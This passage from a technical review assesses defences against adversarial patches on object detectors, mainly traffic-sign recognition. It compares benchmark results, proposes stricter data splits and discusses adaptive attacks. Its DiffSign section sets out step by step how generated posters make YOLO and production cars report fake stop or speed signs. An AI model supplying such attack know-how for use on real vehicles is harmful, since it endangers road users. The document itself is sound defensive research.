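The patches come from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, including five versions of YOLO. Eight of the methods attacked all 11 detectors and produced 88 of the patches, while the other five produced only six. Some of the methods are also related, which makes the set less varied. Three are versions of one attack, T-SEA, that differ in how they update the patch, and two more come from a single paper on adversarial clothing.

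The benchmark's main tests use static white-box attacks. It also includes adaptive attacks, which a later section covers. Zheng et al. tested two of the 11 defences separately because they are certified defences, which work only within stated limits.

To compare the other nine on equal terms, Zheng et al. used each one to find the patch, blanked out that area and then ran the detector under attack. They therefore used only Ad-YOLO's patch boxes and ignored the people it detected.

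### Which defences restored detection

The table gives AP for people under hiding attacks, averaged over the 11 detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector. The last column shows AP on images without patches, where the detectors alone score 92.7%.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP | AP without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Redraws the image with a network trained on clean pictures | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
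| PAD | Compares image regions, with no training on patches | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | Patch class | 63.1% | 26.6% | 92.7% |
| SAC | Network trained to mark patch pixels | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | Looks for areas with high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% |
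| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activations in the detector | 56.7% | 6.4% | 91.0% |
| DIFFender | Uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% |

The three best defences have almost the same mean score, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. An attacker can choose the patch, so the lowest score is more useful than the mean. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a vehicle, whereas NutNet takes about 0.07 seconds.

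The ranking is more reliable than the size of the improvement. Zheng et al. report an average AP of 30.7% without a defence, but in another of their tables the AP under five of their eight main attacks averages 51.9%. The two figures are inconsistent if they cover the same detectors.

NutNet and PAD ranked in the top three without training on any patches. The three defences that did train on patches (NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and SAC) hardly affected clean images, probably because they react mainly to things that resemble their training patches. That could also make them miss unfamiliar patches.

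Zheng et al. also photographed 30 printed patches from up to 9 metres away. Defences that did well on edited images generally did well on these photographs too, except PAD, which often misidentified people as patches.

### Finding the patch does not ensure that the person is found

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which located patches with only average accuracy. Zheng et al. measured this accuracy as the IoU between the pixels a defence marked and the pixels the patch covered, summing the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing.

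SAC and PAD had similar localisation scores against T-SEA, 21% and 24%, but PAD raised AP for people by 37 points and SAC by only 12. PAD tends to mark a lot of background along with the patch, which lowers its localisation score but still removes the patch. SAC tends to mark smaller areas, so it probably leaves more of the patch in place.

The defences located larger patches more accurately, but the detectors then found fewer of the people, probably because the blanked-out area hid more of them. On a speed limit sign, a defence could locate a patch over the digits perfectly, but blanking it out would still leave the speed limit unreadable.

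AP for the attacked object, which Zheng et al. recommend, is the right measure if the vehicle needs to read the sign. If the vehicle only needs the sign to be flagged, the measure that matters is how often the defence marks at least part of the patch, which neither AP nor the localisation score gives directly.

### Naturalistic patches

Most of the defences helped much less against two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, than against three conventional ones. The table shows how many points of AP five of the defences added. AdvPatch is Thys and colleagues' attack.

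| Attack | AP with no defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6% | +12.2 | +19.7 | +42.6 | +37.0 | +31.5 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4% | +14.3 | +19.9 | +23.8 | +28.4 | +35.8 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9% | +18.5 | +23.5 | +40.5 | +34.5 | +38.4 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.5% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +7.8 | +9.7 | +7.0 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.2% | +0.2 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +13.4 | +10.1 |

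Part of the difference arises because the naturalistic patches did less harm, leaving less to recover. If AP without any attack is 92.7%, T-SEA lowered it by about 56 points and GNAP by about 19. Ad-YOLO recovered 35% of the loss from T-SEA, 10% from GNAP and 4% from DM-NAP, while PAD recovered 66%, 50% and 62%. Ad-YOLO is therefore weaker against naturalistic patches even after accounting for the smaller losses, but most of PAD's apparent drop comes from the weaker attacks.

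Zheng et al. measured the frequencies in conventional and naturalistic patches and found little difference, so they rejected an earlier explanation of the weakness. Earlier researchers had argued that conventional patches stand out because they have an unusual amount of high-frequency content, meaning fine detail and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, while naturalistic patches resemble their surroundings.

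They argue instead that naturalistic patches come from a different distribution of images. To test this they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FID means that the two sets are similar. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID between the three conventional attacks was 57 to 75, while the FID between those attacks and the two naturalistic ones, GNAP and DM-NAP, was 149 to 173. The training data for a defence trained on conventional patches would therefore have included little that resembled the naturalistic ones.

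The naturalistic patches were also further from clean images (156 and 159) than the conventional ones were (91 to 127). By this measure, the naturalistic patches evade Ad-YOLO because they differ from other patches, not because they resemble clean images.

An exception in the data supports the same explanation. Against YOLOv2, the conventional TC-EGA patch did not look natural, but it was far from the other two conventional patches, with distances of 142 and 163. NAPGuard detected it poorly, with an AP of 47.5%, compared with 72.9% for T-SEA and 68.4% for AdvPatch.

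The evidence is still narrow because both naturalistic attacks used pictures of dogs. It doesn't show how the defences would handle a patch disguised as graffiti or a shop's logo, either of which is more likely than a dog to appear on a traffic sign. A defence that relies on a typical patch style may have similar trouble. *AntiStyler*, for example, masks pixels with a "random" style, which a patch that looks like a drawing may lack.

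Ad-YOLO also failed against the benchmark's appearing attack, a patch that made YOLOv2 report a person where there was none. AP for the false person, where lower is better, was 35.4% without a defence, 35.1% with Ad-YOLO and 1.0% with NAPGuard. Zheng et al. explain that Ad-YOLO is itself a modified YOLOv2 and classified the patch as a person. This result comes from only one patch, but a sign detector with a patch class could fail in the same way by classifying a fake stop sign as a stop sign instead of a patch.

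### Retraining on more varied patches

Zheng et al. then retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own images. They left out two hiding attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, to test the defences on attacks absent from their training. The table shows AP for people before and after retraining.

| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.8% → 71.6% | 66.6% → 72.5% | 83.6% → 86.3% |
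| GNAP | 70.0% → 76.9% | 72.9% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 85.4% |
| DM-NAP | 68.5% → 76.5% | 69.3% → 76.8% | 71.4% → 85.7% |
| AdvCloak (left out) | 4.17% → 71.29% | 18.29% → 22.36% | 52.21% → 73.16% |
| AdvTshirt (left out) | 34.27% → 64.47% | 8.19% → 37.53% | 50.21% → 70.89% |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 15.09 points across 21 pairings of seven attacks with three defences. SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. Without it, the average is 12.5 points.

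The results for T-SEA, GNAP and DM-NAP don't measure generalisation well, because the defences were trained on those attacks, possibly on the same patches. Each patch appears in 1,000 images, and Zheng et al. used 56,400 of the 94,000 images for training. Since 56,400 is not a multiple of 1,000, they cannot have divided the set by whole patches, and most or all of the patches are probably in both parts.

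AdvCloak and AdvTshirt are a better test, though together they supplied only three patches. More varied training clearly helped SAC and NAPGuard against both. Ad-YOLO improved by 29 points against AdvTshirt but by only 4 against AdvCloak, despite training on the same new data as the others. More varied data was not enough by itself, because something in Ad-YOLO's design or training method also limited its improvement.

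Ad-YOLO's old YOLOv2 base may explain the difference. Retraining a newer YOLO with a patch class on the same images would test this, but the benchmark doesn't include such a model. Ad-YOLO draws boxes while SAC marks pixels, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because NAPGuard also draws boxes.

Zheng et al. also compared their images with two older sets, APRICOT and GAP. GAP has 9,266 images of 25 types of patch. Training on GAP raised SAC's AP under AdvCloak from 4.2% to 63.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having 94 patches. Training on APRICOT, which has more patches than GAP but far fewer photographs, reduced NAPGuard's AP against both attacks by about 9 points. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of a training set's value. APRICOT's small appearing-attack patches may have trained NAPGuard to detect the wrong features.

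Neither of the attacks left out of training was naturalistic. A more direct test of the distribution explanation would be to retrain twice, first without any naturalistic patches and then with GNAP included and only DM-NAP left out.

### Producing more patches, and more kinds

Making a varied training set takes a lot of computing time. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, reduced it by changing how the attack uses its images. The usual attack on their YOLOv5 model took 49.4 hours to optimise one patch on the full set. Their method works in stages:

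1. Draw a random sample of about 550 images.
2. Optimise the patch on that sample for 200 rounds, reducing the step size as the search proceeds, and save the result.
3. Draw a new sample, restore the original step size and continue from the saved patch.

This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, about 11 times as many per hour. The attack success rate fell from 66.9% to 60.0%. The new patches also produced more varied features inside YOLOv5. Lee, Na and colleagues took this as a sign that the patches covered more of the model's weaknesses.

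Adversarial training of YOLOv5 with 50 such patches cut the success rate of those patches from 62.1% to 16.2%. New patches made by running the attack again on the retrained model succeeded 58.8% of the time, so the retraining gave almost no protection against them.

Even the 16.2% is doubtful, because the retrained model had a higher mAP on images with the training patches (75.5%) than on clean images (46.8%), although a patch should make detection harder. The model may have learned to use the patches as markers of the objects' locations, or the test set may have included training photographs. *PBCAT* warns of the first problem and reduces it by varying the patch's position within each object's box.

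*PBCAT* also shows that a defence can need training on a different kind of alteration, not just on more patches. Its developers trained Faster R-CNN without adversarial clothing, whose pattern covers most of the body, then tested it against both patches and the clothing. The table gives AP for people.

| Training | Patch | Clothing (AdvTexture) | Clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
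| Patches and faint changes to the whole image | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| The same, with patches placed where the model was most sensitive | 77.6% | 63.3% | 56.4% |

In a related test, training on patches twice as wide cut AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because the larger patches hid too much of each person for the model to learn from. For signs, the closest equivalent to the clothing is a full printed overlay. A detector trained only on small stickers might fail against one, so designers could try the same mixture of patches and faint changes. *PBCAT* does not test YOLO.

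*REAP* reports more encouraging results for traffic signs. It used adversarial training on several detectors, then tested them with patches made against other, undefended models. In three such tests, the patches succeeded 0%, 3.2% and 13.5% of the time. Patches optimised for a single sign were more effective, but *REAP* still describes all the attacks as having limited effect. However, the retrained detectors do not flag that a sign has been altered.

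### Testing on patches that were not in training

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how far a detection rate drops when the test uses new patches. They pasted ten patches onto photographs from COCO and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and trained simple classifiers to decide whether a whole image contained a patch. The classifiers used features from one of two existing networks, VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT).

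In the first test, Kumar and Agarwal used the same patch for training and testing but on different photographs. The best combination, VGG16 with an AdaBoost classifier, reached 99.3% accuracy on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. In the second, they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, repeating this for each of the ten. The best accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet.

The best method was also different on new patches. AdaBoost, which performed best in the first test, was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy, while ViT features with a linear classifier did best. A designer who used only the first test would have chosen a method that generalised poorly. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such high accuracy "can provide a false sense of security".

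Results also depended on which patch the classifier was trained on. On COCO, the ViT classifier averaged 86% on the other nine patches after training on one patch, but only 73% after training on another. Standard ways of varying the training images, such as changing colours or cutting out areas, made little difference.

The second test was harder than necessary, because a designer would normally train on more than one patch. It was easier in another way, because all ten patches came from the same earlier study. The classifiers did not have to find the patch, and they were not tested on traffic signs specifically.

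### Training sign classifiers without attack examples

A designer can avoid choosing training patches. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) trained classifiers of cropped signs using written descriptions and no attacked images. Their method, LAMDA, is designed to read an altered sign correctly and does not flag it as altered.

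A vision-language model first describes the training signs, for example as an octagonal red sign. A text encoder then turns the descriptions and the class names into vectors. During training, the classifier minimises

L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

L_CE is the usual classification error. L_align is low when the image's features are closer to the description of the correct sign than to the descriptions of other signs. L_proto compares the class scores with targets based on how similar the class names are, so the network learns that two speed limits have more in common than a speed limit and a stop sign. The weights λ and μ were both 1 in the main tests. The vehicle runs only the trained classifier, so LAMDA adds no computing time on the road.

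MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks on German and American signs, using RP2 stickers and two attacks that altered the sign with shadows or patches of light instead of stickers. LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations, while each of nine other defences reduced it in at least one. The comparison left out adversarial training because every method had to use only clean images.

The gains varied widely. With one network, accuracy on German signs under shadows rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. Against RP2, the gains ranged from 1.9 to 7.9 points. When the team replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text as a control, accuracy under shadows was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, which suggests that the content of the descriptions mattered.

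They also attached two printed bars to a real speed limit sign and photographed it from 0.76 to 4.58 metres. The four networks read it correctly in 12 of 16 cases with LAMDA and 6 of 16 without. The test covered only one sign at short range.

The attacks were made against other classifiers and then reused, so an attacker with access to a LAMDA network might do better. All four networks also scored 99.99% on clean German signs, up from between 96.0% and 99.5%. Such uniform scores are a reason to check for overlap between the training and test images.

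### How to split the data

Most patch collections contain many copies of each patch on different photographs, so a random split of the images puts nearly every patch in both the training and test sets. If a collection has 50 patches, each pasted onto the same 100 street scenes, a random split with 80% for training puts about 80 copies of each patch in the training set and 20 in the test set. A good test score then shows that the detector recognises those 50 patches in other pictures, but it could still miss a patch from outside the collection.

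A stricter split would follow these rules:

1. Keep all copies of a patch in the same part. Patches saved during the same optimisation run, like Ad-YOLO's, should also stay together.
2. Keep at least one attack method entirely out of training, along with its variants. The three versions of T-SEA should count as one method.
3. Keep all pictures of the same physical sign in one part, and preferably all pictures from the same street or camera. Otherwise the detector may recognise the background.
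4. Use a third part, separated in the same way, to choose the model and its threshold.

In the example, the designer could train on 40 patches in 80 scenes and test on the other 10 patches in the other 20 scenes. This leaves 3,200 training images and 200 test images. The other 1,600 images combine a training patch with a test scene or a test patch with a training scene, so they belong in neither set. The designer can still use them to check separately how the detector handles new patches in familiar scenes and familiar patches in new scenes. If it does well on both checks but badly on the 200 test images, the problem is the combination of a new patch and a new scene.

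The 200 test images are also weaker evidence than 200 images with different patches would be, because they contain only ten patches. If the detector misses one patch completely, its detection rate drops by 10 percentage points. The designer should therefore report the result for each patch and each attack method as well as the average.

Some attack studies already use different locations for developing and testing an attack. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) optimises a patch on video from one camera and tests it on video from another. Defences need at least as strict a test, because they have to work on streets that their designers never photographed.

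The test also needs the control that IYOLO-TS lacked, in which ordinary stickers, graffiti and plain squares appear in the same positions and sizes as the patches. A detector that flags these as often as the patches may still suit a maintenance crew, but the designer should not describe it as detecting attacks.

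## Finding and blanking out the altered region before the sign is read

Ad-YOLO's patch class is part of the detector. Most of the other defences in the benchmark of 11 leave the detector unchanged and put a separate module in front of it. The module marks suspicious pixels, and the software blanks them out or smooths them before the detector processes the image. A designer can add such a module to any version of YOLO without retraining the detector. Most of the evidence for these modules comes from images of people and everyday objects, and a 2025 test on traffic signs gave much worse results.

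### What masking can recover

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, write the masking step as

X_masked = X_adv ⊙ (1 − M̂)

where M̂ is the module's estimate of the patch's position, with the value 1 for every pixel to remove. If the estimate is perfect, M̂ equals M in the earlier equation for pasting a patch, and substituting that equation gives

X_masked = X ⊙ (1 − M)

The formula no longer contains the patch, but it doesn't contain what the patch covered either. Even a perfect module therefore gives the detector a clean image with that region blank.

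In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how much that hole reduces detection accuracy. They pasted patches of different sizes onto people in the Inria photographs and ran YOLOv2 with and without their defence, NutNet. They then replaced the patches with plain grey squares. The table gives AP for people, which was 84.7% with nothing pasted on.

| Patch height, as a share of the diagonal of the person's box | Patch, no defence | Patch, with NutNet | Plain grey square |
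|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 34.4% | 33.4% |

NutNet's scores are within four points of those for the grey squares, so it did about as well as masking can. With the largest patches, AP still fell by more than half.

### Modules trained on patches

SAC, the defence in *Segment and Complete*, uses a network called a U-Net to estimate how likely each pixel is to belong to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it on 55,000 images with patches made to attack Faster R-CNN. They then searched for patches that the U-Net failed to mark and trained it on those as well.

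The U-Net often marks only part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. It compares the marked area with every square of a given size s × s and counts the pixels where the two disagree. If the count is at most γ · s², where γ is a chosen tolerance, SAC removes the whole square. For a 20 × 20 patch and γ = 0.25, the limit is 100 pixels. If the U-Net marks 320 of the patch's 400 pixels and 10 pixels outside it, the count is 80 + 10 = 90, so SAC removes the entire patch. Slightly shifted squares may also pass the test, which would extend the mask beyond the patch.

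On COCO, patches of 100 × 100 pixels lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%, and SAC raised it to 45.0% with no loss on clean images. Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches from APRICOT, where it cut the attack success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs).

SAC does much worse on patches unlike those in its training set. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that its naturalistic patches got past SAC, possibly because SAC was trained on patches that look like noise. SAC showed the same weakness in the benchmark.

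*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a patch detector designed for naturalistic patches. Like Ad-YOLO, it draws boxes around patches, but it does not look for people or signs. During training, an extra error term penalises differences between the features of a normal image and those of a modified version, to make the model rely on whatever makes a patch harmful. When the model is in use, another component suppresses features typical of natural pictures. The paper reports an average improvement of 60.24% in AP for naturalistic patches over earlier methods.

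NAPGuard detects small patches poorly. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard's average precision for patches was 99.5% on Inria, which it had trained on, but only 43% to 58% on four other datasets. In high-resolution images it often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch. A sticker on a distant sign would probably be at least as hard to find.

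### Modules that look for unusual texture

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) needs no examples of patches. Because patches contain a lot of fine, high-contrast detail, it looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them. In Liu and colleagues' test, LGS raised mAP under the 100 × 100 patches from 14.4% to 35.2%, but lowered mAP on clean images from 49.0% to 42.7%.

Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in an area are:

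H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window that is half pure black and half pure white has an entropy of 1 bit, while one in which all 256 brightness values are equally common has 8 bits. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, found that the average entropy of patches was at least 30% higher than that of natural images. Their method works as follows:

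1. Slide a window over the image and compute the entropy at each position.
2. Keep the areas above a threshold, μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, w₁ sets how cautious the system is, and w₂ adapts the threshold to the current image.
3. Remove small scattered areas, which are mostly the edges of ordinary objects.
4. Use an autoencoder to expand the remaining areas into the full shape of a patch.
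5. Fill that shape with colours from the surrounding pixels, a process called inpainting.

Jedi did much better indoors than outdoors. On indoor images of people, a patch lowered AP from 91.5% to 39.6%, and Jedi restored it to 88.2%. On Inria's outdoor photographs, a patch lowered AP from 53.2% to 12.2%, and Jedi restored it only to 28.0%. Outdoor scenes, including roads, contain more areas with naturally high entropy, such as trees and buildings.

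### Redrawing the image in small blocks

NutNet is an autoencoder, like the network Ersü used to find damaged signs, but it redraws the whole scene in blocks instead of a cropped sign. It splits a 416 × 416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels. A patch takes up a small part of the image but can fill a block, which makes it easier to distinguish from its surroundings.

An autoencoder trained only on clean images may learn to copy anything, including adversarial patches. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues also pasted blocks of random noise onto the training images and trained NutNet to output noise for those areas rather than reproduce them. They used no adversarial patches in training.

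NutNet marks a block if its average reconstruction error exceeds one threshold, then marks individual pixels within that block if their error exceeds another. It fills the marked pixels with grey. Using both thresholds reduces detection accuracy on clean images less than using either alone. In a test with YOLOv3, AP for detecting people in images without a patch was 96.1% with no defence, 95.1% with both thresholds, 91.2% with only the block threshold and 89.5% with only the pixel threshold.

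Lin and colleagues also tested NutNet against an appearing attack. They made a patch that YOLOv2 detected as a stop sign and pasted it into 1,000 street images. The table gives AP for the false stop sign, where lower is better.

| Detector | No defence | SAC | Jedi | LGS | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 90.0% | 99.0% | 86.1% | 93.9% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 80.6% | 84.7% | 75.6% | 63.6% | 8.1% |
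| YOLOv4 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 88.8% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.2% | 71.5% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 0.1% |

Only NutNet removed most of the false signs. But the test didn't measure how many genuine stop signs it would have left in place, so a module that greyed out everything resembling a sign would have scored just as well.

Lin and colleagues also report that NutNet masked 97% of each patch's area, compared with 53% for SAC and 39% for Jedi. This measure has the same gap, because it ignores everything masked outside the patch, so blanking out the entire image would score 100%. Zheng et al.'s benchmark used a measure that does count pixels masked outside the patch, and found NutNet only average at locating patches.

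### Processing time

Lin and colleagues measured speed on street images from KITTI, a driving dataset. NAPGuard was not part of this test.

| Method | Cue | Treatment of the marked area | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Similarity to training patches | Blacked out | About half the normal speed |
| LGS | Sharp differences between pixels | Smoothed | About 5% slower |
| Jedi | High entropy | Filled in from its surroundings | About 1 frame per second |
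| NutNet | High reconstruction error | Greyed out | About 8% slower |

A car travelling at 50 km/h and processing one frame per second covers about 14 metres between frames, so Jedi would be too slow in this form. It is less clear whether SAC would be, because it was the fastest defence in Zheng et al.'s tests.

### Why signs are a difficult case

Like a patch, a traffic sign is a small, flat, printed shape with strong colours and sharp edges, designed to stand out from its surroundings. The black digits on a white speed limit sign produce some of the largest differences between neighbouring pixels in a street scene, so LGS could smooth the digits away.

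Jedi's cue, high entropy, may suit signs better, since a sign with two or three flat colours has low entropy. But a plain black sticker, like the one Etim and Szefer used to fool their classifier, also has low entropy, so Jedi would probably leave it in place.

NutNet's blocks are also large compared with a distant sign. A sign 20 pixels wide spans only two or three blocks in each direction, so blanking a few with high reconstruction error could remove most of it. The usual accuracy figure, mAP, might not reveal this because it is averaged over all of COCO's 80 classes. NutNet lowered mAP on clean COCO images by 0.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the YOLO version. If AP for stop signs fell from 70% to 3% and the other classes were unaffected, mAP would drop by only 0.8 points.

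The head and legs may be enough for a detector to find a person partly covered by a patch, but a speed limit depends on one or two digits. If the module masks the first digit of "130", the sign reads "30", and if it masks the left side of the 8 in "80", the sign may also look like "30". The defence itself would then give the vehicle a wrong speed limit. A stop sign is less vulnerable because its shape matters more than its wording, but a mask over the octagon's upper edge could hide it, as snow did in Riya and colleagues' tests.

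Filling the hole with something more realistic doesn't recover a hidden digit. Lin and colleagues added an image generator to NutNet, which raised AP for people by about four points on average but cut the speed by more than half. A generator can fill in a plausible shoulder, but it can't determine whether a hidden digit was a 3 or a 5. Jedi's inpainting would probably fill the space with the sign's white background.

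For signs, it may be better to use the mask to raise a warning than to blank out the region. Liu and colleagues note that SAC's mask can also trigger an alert. The detector could read the original image, and the software could attach a warning to any sign that overlaps the mask, as with a patch class. *NutVLM* (2026), which protects driving systems based on vision-language models, has a similar option. Its NutNet++ can cover a patch with a visible warning symbol instead of greying it out.

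A flag is useful only if the module leaves most genuine signs unflagged. The DiffSign paper tested this for two of the three patch finders it used.

### DiffSign: posters that detectors read as signs

DiffSign is an appearing attack. It produces a picture, such as a red shape with a ghost or a panda on it, that a detector reports as a stop sign or speed limit sign. An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a lorry without touching a real sign.

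*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes how the attack works:

1. The attacker writes a description of a sign but replaces a feature that people rely on. For a stop sign, "with a ghost paint on it" might replace the word STOP.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces a picture from the description.
3. The software pastes the picture into a street scene, varying its angle, and runs YOLOv5.
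4. The software adjusts the generator's inputs to reduce an error score, then produces a new picture and repeats the process.

The error score is L = L_s + λ · L_d, where λ sets the balance between two aims. L_d measures how far the detector is from reporting the target sign. For the candidate boxes that best match the picture's position, it is the mean of

max(0, T − s)²

where s is the box's score for the target sign and T is the detector's confidence threshold. With T = 0.25, a box that scores 0.05 adds 0.04, and one that scores 0.25 or more adds nothing. L_s is low when the picture matches the replacement part of the description, such as the ghost, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

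Without L_d, the attack's success rates were below 1%. Without L_s, its success rate against stop-sign detection rose from 82.2% to 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word STOP, so people could recognise them as stop signs.

Stable Diffusion could not imitate Chinese speed limit signs from a description alone, and the attack succeeded on only 14.6% of them. Starting from a picture of a real sign raised the success rate to 82.5%. Making one attack took 27 minutes on a single GPU.

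The team printed the pictures as 60 × 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from several angles and up to 30 metres away. Overall, YOLOv5 reported the target sign in 83.3% of frames.

| Imitated sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign posters also worked on detectors that had not been used to make them. The poster succeeded in 81% of frames with YOLO11 and 100% with Faster R-CNN when seen from straight ahead in sunshine. With YOLO11, the rate fell to 41% at 20 to 25 metres and was 62% at 25 to 30 metres.

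The team then drove two production cars of different brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, with the poster either in front of the car or to the side. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the posters imitated a 5 km/h limit sign for one car and a "children crossing" sign for the other. The imitated sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs. This test shows that the posters fooled the recognition systems, but not that either car braked. In a separate simulation with a stop-sign poster, the vehicle stopped in all ten runs, whereas three rival designs never made it stop.

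In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so it might still seem odd to many people, even if they didn't take it for a traffic sign.

### Three patch finders against DiffSign

DiffSign tests NAPGuard, SAC and NutNet against its attack. For NAPGuard and NutNet, it also reports how many genuine signs the detector still found.

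| Defence | Attack success rate | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

The paper gives no undefended success rate for this test. In the digital tests of the stop-sign attack, that rate was 82.2% against YOLOv5. If the comparison is fair, NAPGuard stopped essentially none of the attacks.

NutNet weakened the attack most, but it also made the detector miss almost all genuine signs. In a test with 100 genuine signs and 100 DiffSign pictures, the detector would report 4 of the genuine signs and 44 of the DiffSign pictures, so 92% of its reports would be wrong. Using NutNet's mask to flag suspect signs would not help either, since it would probably flag almost every genuine sign.

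SAC is hard to judge without the missing figure. It may have blocked some of the attacks with little effect on genuine signs, or it may have blanked out many genuine signs too.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* attributes the results to the similarity between DiffSign pictures and genuine signs, which makes a defence mask both or keep both. This explanation fits NAPGuard, which kept most of both, better than NutNet, where the false signs survived 11 times as often as the genuine ones. Perhaps the generated pictures, with their shading and painted detail, looked more like the photographs NutNet had learned to redraw than flat printed signs did. The genuine signs may also have been smaller in the image, but the paper doesn't give their sizes.

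Less sensitive thresholds could preserve more genuine signs, but they would also let more false objects through. In Lin and colleagues' tests with YOLOv2, moving from the most to the least sensitive setting raised AP for people on clean images from 80.0% to 87.7%, but also raised AP for a false person created by an appearing attack from 0% to 45.7%.

Simpler filters did not stop DiffSign either. The team tried JPEG compression, added noise, two kinds of smoothing and reducing the number of colours. At high strength, every filter except colour reduction blocked some attacks, but not all.

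### Why there is no patch to find

A patch finder looks for a region that doesn't match the rest of the image. A sticker on a stop sign has a border, and its texture may differ from that of the sign around it. With a DiffSign poster, the whole poster is the attack, so there is no unaltered sign to compare it with. To mask it correctly, the patch finder would have to recognise that the poster isn't a traffic sign, which is what the detector was supposed to do.

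NutNet's success against Lin and colleagues' false stop signs is consistent with this. Their attack optimised individual pixels, which tends to leave a noisy texture that a patch finder can detect even when no real sign is present. DiffSign's images lack this texture because they come from a generator trained to make realistic pictures.

ContraNet, another defence in the DiffSign tests, checks whether an image's meaning is consistent with the class the network assigned to it. It detected DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even though people might not be able to read that text. The paper gives no detection rates.

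DiffSign suggests making detectors rely more on wording, because people do. Another of its tests removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign. When the description left out the wording, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, but people recognised one in only 19%. If a detector required the word STOP, the attacker would have to print it legibly, and passers-by would be more likely to notice a fake sign.

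This change could make detectors worse at reading vandalised signs. Graffiti and stickers often cover a stop sign's lettering but leave the red octagon visible, and a detector that needed the lettering would miss some of these signs.

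## Attacks designed around the defence

DiffSign's pictures got past NAPGuard although nobody had designed them to. An attacker who knows which defence a vehicle uses can search for a patch that defeats both the detector and the defence. Since 2017, researchers have broken more than thirty published defences with such adaptive attacks. Nearly all of those defences protected image classifiers, and adaptive tests on traffic-sign detectors are still rare.

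### Why a high catch rate can mislead

A catch rate is an average over the patches used in the test. Suppose a defence flags 98 of 100 test patches. An attacker with a copy of the defence can try all 100, pick one of the two it misses and print as many copies as needed. The catch rate against those copies may be close to zero. An adaptive attack is more efficient because it uses the defence's scores to guide the search for a patch that gets through.

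Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test a defence that closely resembles a patch class. Other researchers had added an extra class for attacked images to a classifier of handwritten digits. The new classifier flagged 98.5% of attacks made against the original. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack program on the classifier with the extra class, and the attack succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

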